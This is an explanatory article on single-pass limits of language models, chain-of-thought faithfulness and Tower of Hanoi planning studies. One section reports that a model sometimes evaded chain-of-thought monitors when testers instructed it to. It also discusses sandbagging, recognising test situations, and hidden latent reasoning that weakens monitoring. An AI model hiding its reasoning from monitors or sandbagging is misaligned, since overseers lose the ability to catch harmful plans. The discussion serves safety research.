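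## What a language model can answer without writing steps

The strongest models can now answer most school mathematics questions without writing steps, but they still have only one forward pass to compute the first token of the answer. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them, explains why a single pass has limits, but finding the limit for a particular model and question requires experiments. In experiments from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than any earlier model.

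### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for every token in its input and revises all the lists in each layer. In a step called attention, each token's list first takes in information from earlier tokens. A small network then processes each list separately. A layer processes all the lists in parallel, so it can do a lot of computation at once, but its results can only feed into later layers. A model with 80 layers therefore has 80 rounds in which to build on earlier results, whether the prompt has ten words or a hundred thousand.

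Theorists compare such networks to Boolean circuits, in which gates combine yes-or-no values and the depth is the longest path from input to output. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses two classes of problems that such circuits can solve. For both classes, the circuits' depth stays fixed as the input grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

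- **AC0** allows NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. A single OR gate can report whether any of a million sensors has gone off.
- **TC0** also allows majority gates, which report whether more than half of their inputs are on. AC0 circuits cannot do this for inputs of every length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs, some by Merrill and Sabharwal, that a transformer answering without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. Li and colleagues tightened the limit to AC0 for transformers that round every number to a fixed number of digits, as real computers do. More training cannot remove either limit, because the proofs hold for any weights.

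Some simple problems seem to lie outside both classes. Suppose that five boxes stand in a row and a list of moves rearranges them:

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap the first two boxes: B A C D E
- Move the first box to the end: A C D E B
- Swap the second and fifth boxes: A B D E C
- Move the first box to the end: B D E C A

Mathematically, the task is to compose permutations of five objects. Theorists widely conjecture that this problem is not in TC0. If they are right, every transformer has some list length beyond which it cannot always give the final order in a single pass.

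A model that writes out each row avoids this limit. It computes each new row from only the previous row and the next move, which takes the same few layers however long the list is. A thousand moves take a thousand rows, and each row adds at least one forward pass.

### How much the written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a transformer can solve with a given number of written steps, which may depend on the input length n.

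| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n (10 steps for 1,000 tokens) | At most L, the problems that a computer can solve with working memory of about log n |
| About n | Everything that a finite automaton can do, including the box problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

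A few steps on a long input therefore add little. With log n steps, a transformer still cannot determine in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, unless a standard conjecture is false. With about n² steps it can. For t steps, the general result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The left side means that t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The right side means that t written steps cannot solve a problem that needs much more than t + log n cells of memory.

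Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In effect, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers modulo a fixed number, which a circuit can do in parallel, needed very few layers. Composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit needed many layers without written steps, but only a few with them.

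The majority votes in the previous section improved scores considerably, but a vote over many short attempts cannot always replace one long attempt. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which the prompt lists the links of a network in random order, and the model must say which of two points is connected to a starting point. One chain of polynomial length can solve this. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss, again assuming a standard conjecture, because the vote adds only one layer of circuitry and the whole arrangement stays inside TC0.

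### What the theorems leave open

These results concern inputs that grow without limit, and they require a correct answer for every input. A question about four moves, or forty, has a fixed length, and the network may have enough layers to answer it or may have seen the answer in training. The theorems also describe what some choice of weights could compute, and training may not find those weights. They therefore don't show that a model will fail on a particular question, or that writing steps will lead it to the right answer.

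In a later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a network of fixed depth can handle. A network can shorten the box problem by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, instead of applying the moves one after the other. A thousand moves then take about ten rounds, and a million take about twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for any finite-automaton problem on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. Each doubling of the length requires about four more layers.

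By these figures, an 80-layer model is far from the theoretical limit, but they assume the best possible weights and a network that uses all its layers on one problem. The calculation still seems a fair guide, because the depth that small transformers needed in the accompanying training experiments closely matched the prediction. For a general-purpose model, the only way to find out what it can do in one pass is to test it.

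### Human minutes without written steps

For *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, code, factual knowledge, tool use and AI safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

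The researchers expressed each model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For some benchmarks they had measured human times, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times from examples. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time t, which one can write as

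p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)^a)

Here t₅₀ is the time horizon, and a describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals t₅₀, the fraction is 1 and the success rate is one half.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a wide 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. To check this without relying on human times, Ward and colleagues also measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

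METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, had found that the horizon doubled every 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. The two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning, not to more reasoning within a pass. Extending their own trend, they expected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

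### GPT-6 Astra

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to have already passed the 2028 figure. Researchers ran it on 37 benchmarks from the suite, and it matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33.

| Benchmark, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following chains of up to ten facts listed in the prompt | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| GSM1k, newer problems in the style of GSM8K | 84% | 97% |
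| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2, visual pattern puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra's time horizon was hard to calculate because it scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks. Estimating the 50% point on a curve requires enough tasks that the model fails, and this suite had few long tasks. On the short-answer benchmarks, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no useful upper end. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

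The upper end of that range depends heavily on the assumption. With three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten, the estimate was 39 minutes and the interval reached almost five hours. One critic objected that nothing in the data showed that Astra would fail every two-hour task, and that it might not have a well-defined horizon. The lower end is firmer, because when the researchers instead dropped the benchmarks on which Astra's scores no longer varied, they still got 9 minutes, three times GPT-5.5's horizon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that suggest roughly a tenfold increase.

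Astra is wrong half the time on tasks at its 19-minute horizon, so people cannot rely on it for tasks of that length. Its success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer, and the same fit that gives 19 minutes for 50% success gives only a minute and a half for 80%.

A smaller and less systematic test shows more directly how many steps Astra can take in one pass. A researcher wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, in which each fact is needed to look up the next. The researcher told Astra to give the final answer as its first token, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every reply. One group of questions starts from a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model must count the letters in that inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Each version of the question describes the capital differently.

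| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaces "the Danube" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaces "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a fact to look up, and Astra's accuracy falls each time. With 20 or 50 samples per model on each question, the gap between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall from 100% to 20% could not. The researcher's rough summary was that Astra manages four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol manages two or three. When the prompt gave one worked example of a cipher, neither model ever decoded a short message written in it.

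A person who knew the facts could probably answer any of the airport questions within two minutes, but Astra got the longest one wrong four times out of five. When the facts are in the prompt, however, it follows ten hops perfectly. The time horizon is therefore an average over very different tasks and a poor guide to performance on any one kind.

### Filler tokens and looped layers

It is unclear why Astra can do so much more in one pass. Adding filler tokens, meaningless text such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer gives a model more computation without written reasoning. In the 2022 experiments, a row of dots did not help, but newer models do benefit from filler. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% without filler and 51% when the prompt ended with it, and repeating the problem several times helped just as much. Astra's score on competition mathematics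 rose by 12 points with 500 filler tokens, but ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points on a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers.

Filler tokens add width by giving the network more positions at which to compute, but they don't add depth because they carry no intermediate results back to the first layer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with any polynomial amount of filler solve exactly the problems in TC0, so in theory filler cannot replace written steps on serial problems. On a question of fixed length, the model may still need the extra width.

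A looped transformer adds depth by sending its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Each token gets 44 layers' worth of computation, with the weights of only 22. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers' worth of computation per token.

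A model that loops a fixed number of times is still a network of fixed depth, though a deeper one, so the TC0 limit still applies. The limit no longer applies if the number of loops grows with the length of the input. In their second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about log n loops are enough to solve the box problem and the route problem for inputs of any length. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a looped model can in theory imitate a chain of thought, with each loop replacing a written step. These steps would exist only as numbers inside the network, so nobody could read them.

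OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra has looped layers. The news site The Information reported that it does shortly before the launch, and Raschka thought it highly likely in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would fit either a stack of layers that runs twice or a model that has more layers.

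Researchers also disagree about whether depth explains Astra's results. Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture. Raschka expects that better training and data account for most of Astra's improvement, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. One hypothesis for the multi-hop results is that a network stores some facts in its early layers but identifies which ones are needed only in its late layers, too late to retrieve them in the same pass. A second loop could then retrieve them.

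#### Measuring depth that nobody can read

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure for this kind of unseen computation. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through something people can interpret, such as written text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the definition precise enough that a company can calculate the depth from a design before training the model. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research's version of the paper gives approximately

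depth = layers × (4 × log₂ of the list length per token + log₂ of the text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Take a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and room for 131,072 tokens of text. Its depth is 80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 elementary operations in sequence. If it runs all its layers twice, the depth is 13,760. If it instead takes 1,000 reasoning steps and passes its internal numbers from one to the next without turning them into text, the depth is almost 7 million. A model that writes 1,000 steps in words stays at 6,880, because the count starts again at each written token.

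No open model with written reasoning has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly. The doubling Pachocki described would thus be a modest change compared with what reasoning without text would bring, though Redwood Research notes that even doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. The measure counts every written token as interpretable, even if later training has made the text hard to follow. A low depth limits how much a model can work out unseen between tokens but does not guarantee that the tokens are informative.

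### Whether the written steps lead to the answer

A model that could answer at once may still write out steps, and those steps may have little influence on its answer. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to the answer. Reasoning can be correct without being faithful, so a proof checker can accept a proof even if the model reached the conclusion in a different way. Faithfulness matters when people read the steps to find out why a model answered or acted as it did.

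#### Deleting a step

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity". They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including GSM8K and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Necessity on film reviews | Necessity on GSM8K |
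|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three patterns. They call reasoning "genuine" if it improves the score and single steps matter, as with o4-mini, and "decorative" if neither is true, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews. They call it "scaffolding" if it improves the score but removing a single step hardly ever matters, as with Kimi-K2.5, which solved 2% of the mathematics problems without steps and 96% with them.

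The Kimi result also shows that this test can easily underestimate the role of steps. If someone deletes 23 − 20 = 3 from the solution to the cafeteria problem in the previous section, the 3 still appears in 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer stays the same even though the model needed the subtraction. If the question is about a film review, the model can make up for a deleted step by reading the review again.

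Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model had k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step could block at most one route in k. GPT-5.4's necessity score of 0.1% would then imply a thousand routes to a verdict on a film review, which is absurd. Their argument assumes that every deletion blocks a route, but a deletion blocks nothing if the model can recover the missing content from the surrounding text. Low necessity is therefore good evidence that a model can do without any one sentence, but much weaker evidence that it ignored the reasoning.

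Their explanation for the differences, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes reasoning genuine, is also uncertain. They inferred from Grok-4's behaviour that it lacked such training, because its developer has not disclosed the method. They also cite a study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

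#### Changing a step from the inside

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, replaced the content of a step instead of deleting it. Their questions took two to six lookups in a list of facts and used invented names, so models could not know the answers from training. For each step, they prepared a second version of the list in which that step led to a different name. They ran the model on this version, recorded the numbers inside the network at the point where it stated the step, and copied them into the original run. If the model used the step, its final answer should change to a specific other name that the researchers had worked out beforehand.

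In Qwen3-4B, this happened for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied the same numbers to a random place. The usual test, which edits the visible text, gave 88.2%, so it somewhat overstates how much a model depends on its steps. The gap was widest on the easiest questions. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its rate fell from 68% on questions with two lookups to 30% on those with six. Two small models of one family on an artificial task are a weak basis for generalising, but the method has an advantage over deletion because it lets researchers predict the exact wrong answer that should appear.

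#### Judging importance by reading

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell which steps in a model's solution matter. They cut off small Qwen3 models' solutions to mathematics problems after each step and had the model continue 50 times from there. The share of continuations that reach the original final answer shows how settled the answer is at that point. A step counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changes this share by more than 10 percentage points.

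Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, and they did not stand out in the text. In one geometry solution, two sentences began with a suspicion that there was an earlier mistake. The first changed nothing, but the second led the model to get a sign wrong in a point's position and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Language models did poorly at judging from the text how important each step was. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge would fall short of a perfect score, but the best model reached only one-ninth of the score a perfect judge could get. A model trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on solutions with correct answers. Wrong solutions may have been easier because the important step was often the one that stated the answer.

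The 2% here is consistent with the 77% of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane. In the cafeteria problem, a model that starts again after the question will almost always write 23 − 20 = 3. Writing that step therefore does not change the likely answer, and the step has no importance by Du and colleagues' measure. But if someone changed the 3 to a 5, the answer would change too. Most steps produce results that were already predictable, and a few change the outcome.

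Du and colleagues also found that in Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode, 24% of the solutions were more likely than not to end correctly at every point from the first step on. With the reasoning mode, 61% were. Readers will therefore often find no step in the text where the model discovers the answer. These results do not show that the model could have given those answers without writing steps, since every continuation still wrote them out.

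### What monitors lose

Developers use a second model, the monitor, to read an agent's chain of thought and raise an alarm if the agent plans something harmful. This works best when a harmful task is too long for a single pass, because the agent then has to write part of its plan where the monitor can read it. The protection weakens as models become able to complete longer tasks without writing steps, even if they conceal nothing on purpose.

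OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes shorter and less informative chains of thought, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. Most of the difference in monitorability disappears when the chains are longer. Astra also has more control over how its reasoning reads, and it sometimes succeeded in evading monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and OpenAI's other tests indicate that Astra follows safety restrictions more reliably than Sol. The company is confident that changes in architecture did not cause the greater control, but it is still investigating what did.

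A monitor that checks only actions can catch many serious violations, such as deleting files without permission. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is harder to catch because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake. The model's written reasoning was the best available evidence for telling them apart. Ward and colleagues judge that three minutes' worth of reasoning is enough to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long deception. They were judging GPT-5.5, and Astra's horizon is several times longer.

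One alternative is to read the numbers inside the network directly. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on these numbers can distinguish important steps from removable ones, even before the model has written the steps that follow. A reader with only the text could not do this accurately. OpenAI is looking into monitors of this kind, but recognising an important step is easier than recognising a harmful intention, for which researchers have far fewer reliable training examples.

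## Tower of Hanoi and other long plans

Most of the problems so far took a few steps. A plan can take hundreds, and one illegal action in the middle can make all the later ones useless. Researchers often study long plans with the Tower of Hanoi, because they can lengthen the puzzle without changing its rules and a short program can check every move.

### The puzzle and its solution

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

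The solution is recursive, which means that it contains smaller versions of itself. To move n discs from the first peg to the third:

1. Move the top n − 1 discs to the second peg.
2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
3. Move the n − 1 discs from the second peg to the third.

The first and last steps are each the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so the player solves them the same way, down to a single disc. To move three discs, numbered from the smallest, from peg A to peg C with B as the spare, the moves are 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C and 1 to C.

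If M(n) is the number of moves needed for n discs, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves without making any single move harder.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p and one wrong move ruins the attempt, it completes t moves with probability p^t.

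| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) | 20 discs (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 99.9999% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 35% |

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) moves without a mistake, or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. This gives 69 moves at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that progress is hard to see on short tests. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on single questions, but it makes the task that a model can complete half the time ten times as long.

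The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from one. It can underestimate the success rate. At 99.9% accuracy, an attempt at ten discs contains one wrong move on average. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the attempts, about ten in each, 90% of the attempts are perfect, instead of the 36% the formula gives. A model may also notice a mistake and repair it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a legal but pointless move only makes the solution longer.

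The formula can also overestimate the chance of success, because the error rate may rise during the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

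The researchers then wrote false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more false totals it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns from the input also helped.

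In a second test, the models received all the words at once. Without written steps, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers. With written steps, GPT-5 added 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Addition is a fairly easy test because a network can combine the numbers in pairs, like the moves in the box problem. It is harder to find a shortcut to the position of the discs after a thousand moves without knowing the pattern.

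### Apple's experiment

The best-known study of failures on long puzzles is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with their counterparts that answer without long reasoning. They added OpenAI's o3-mini for some comparisons. Each model made 25 attempts, without tools, at every size of four puzzles. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator carried out each list of moves and recorded the first illegal move.

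On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and all the models failed on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect at five discs. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and their accuracy soon fell to zero.

Three further results made the paper controversial:

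- The first wrong move came early, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 moves for eight discs, and around move 100 of the 1,023 for ten.
- As the puzzles became too hard, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.
- Putting the recursive algorithm in the prompt did not help. The models failed at about the same number of discs as before.

A first error around move 100 is consistent with an accuracy of about 99% per move. If the error rate were constant, the first error would come at about the same move regardless of the number of discs. But Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve discs, even though it got past move 100 with ten. Accumulated error is therefore only part of the explanation.

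Solution length was also a poor predictor of difficulty across different puzzles. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 crossings, but Claude typically made a mistake by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of this puzzle in training.

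### Which objections hold

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It criticizes the experiment on several grounds, some stronger than others.

The first criticism is that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a list for twelve discs takes some 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes 82,000, so the limit of 64,000 made the largest puzzles impossible. This was fair, and Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above twelve discs. But the list for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their lists short to avoid long answers. Some do, but that doesn't explain why a model makes an illegal move after 40 legal ones.

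Asking for only a few moves at a time is a better test of this objection. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, already struggling at four discs. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

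Lawsen's objection about the river crossings is correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. The revised paper drops them and notes that the models were already failing at three pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the small puzzles with a boat for two, and it also took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which needs about 200 moves. It did worst on four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

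Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is a textbook standard, and that they wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves. They compare their test to a mathematics exam that forbids software. The program is the better answer for anyone who needs the 32,767 moves, because an interpreter will print them all without error. But it is poor evidence that a model can keep track of a long sequence in writing.

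The program also makes the system a hybrid, so this rebuttal supports part of the case it was meant to weaken. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus repeats the lesson he drew from Apple's paper in 2025, that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms.

Some critics blamed the random choice of tokens, which gives every long list of moves many chances to go wrong. Apple's researchers tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token. It then solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18% when tokens were chosen randomly.

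Apple's central observation therefore holds, but more narrowly than the paper's title suggests. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred simple moves, even when the prompt included instructions for doing so. Sinha and colleagues call this a failure of execution rather than planning, since the models evidently had the right procedure and followed it for dozens of moves.

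### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, although it was the best model overall and solved about 80% of all the puzzles. It also solved every level of a puzzle about satisfying logical formulas. The models had no tools, and the test counted any answer in the wrong format as a failure. The six models are older than the flagships of late 2026, so the study is weak evidence of where those would fail.

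*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) provides more recent evidence about long tasks, using simulated scientific investigations. A strong model solved 8 of 14 investigations with eight stages, while a scripted reference program solved 13. The researchers then tested GPT-6.1 Sol on drafts of longer investigations, with 12 to 20 stages. In all 32 failures on these, the model used up its whole budget. In 29 of them, it had written fewer notes than its notebook could hold. In the other three, it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its input. This poor record-keeping is a different weakness from misplacing a disc, and neither a calculator nor a planner would fix it.

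### One move per call, with a vote

One remedy is to make each step so small that a program can correct errors before they spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs in this way, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. An ordinary program ran the whole process:

1. It sent the model the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position after it.
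2. It threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It kept asking the same question until one answer had three more votes than any other.
4. It put the winning position into the next prompt.

The model made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. *LEAD* (2026) also supplies the strategy and requires both the move and the new position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

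The voting rule works like a betting game in which the first player to lead by k points wins. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, then the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 99.9%, which is roughly what GPT-4.1-mini achieved in its short replies, the effect on a million moves is dramatic:

| Lead needed to win | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving 20 discs |
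|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move. Voting on longer stretches would take far more computation, because two long answers rarely match move for move. A vote over whole answers, as in the mathematics experiments, can only choose among attempts that may all contain an error.

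As before, the calculation assumes that errors are independent. Two runs over 10,000 sampled moves had no errors in common, but in the full run the model repeatedly made errors on some positions, one of which took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious replies helped. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and discarding malformed ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

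The result concerns only execution, because the researchers gave the model the strategy. They also chose a puzzle in which a few numbers contain all the information needed for the next step. The recursive algorithm produces the same list of moves without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that someone must find suitable small steps for the method to work, and they leave open how many important problems can be divided this way. A business plan or a medical diagnosis has no obvious equivalent to moving one disc at a time.

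### Leaving the plan to a symbolic planner

The other remedy is to use a symbolic planner instead of the network to do the planning. The planner needs a description of the starting position, the goal and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. For example, a disc can be moved only if nothing lies on top of it and the target peg is empty or has a larger disc on top. After the move, the disc is on the new peg and no longer on the old one. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting position to the goal. If the descriptions are right, every step of its plan is legal.

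In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tried this at Tufts University on a robot version of the Tower of Hanoi, with blocks in place of discs. They compared vision-language-action models (VLAs) with a hybrid that included a symbolic planner. VLAs extend the approach of language models to robots by turning images and instructions into movements. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* adds the training times.

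| | Hybrid with planner | Standard VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 3 blocks | 95% | 34% (best VLA) |
| Success with 4 blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | over a day and a half |
| Energy for training | about 1% of the VLA's | nearly 100 times the hybrid's |

The hybrid was clearly better, but the zero on the four-block puzzle is weaker evidence than it looks, because that puzzle takes 15 moves and the three-block one takes 7. If the best VLA had been equally reliable on every move, the extra length alone would have cut its success rate from 34% to about 10%. The same calculation lowers the hybrid's rate from 95% to 90%, so its actual 78% means that it also did somewhat worse per move on the larger puzzle. Even with a correct plan, a robot still has to recognise, grip and put down the blocks, and the remaining failures presumably arose there.

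Marcus thinks the study vindicates Apple's paper, and it does show another kind of network failing as the puzzle grows. But it tested robot controllers, so it cannot settle the argument about chatbots that reason in writing. Marcus also points out that the hybrid is purpose-built and that neurosymbolic methods will not solve every problem. Being purpose-built also partly explains why the hybrid saves time and energy, since it already has a planner and does not have to learn planning from examples.

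A planner can also work without hand-written symbols. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a model that learns from data a robot arm collected by playing with the puzzle, then plans by linking transitions it has observed. On a physical Tower of Hanoi with four discs, the model achieved 100% "task progress", a measure that gives credit for partial solutions. Another learned model reached 27%, even though people had set intermediate goals for it. In this comparison, planning ahead appears to matter more than having hand-written rules.

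*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) divides household tasks between a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, and a search program. The model looks for the few facts that matter to the task and writes them, along with the goal, in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The search program then finds the actions. This succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulated home environment and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, depending on the model. A small model in this arrangement was more reliable than a much larger one working alone. As with the Austrian route planner, the search cannot correct a fact that the model wrote down wrongly.

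### LLM-Modulo and plans that models check themselves

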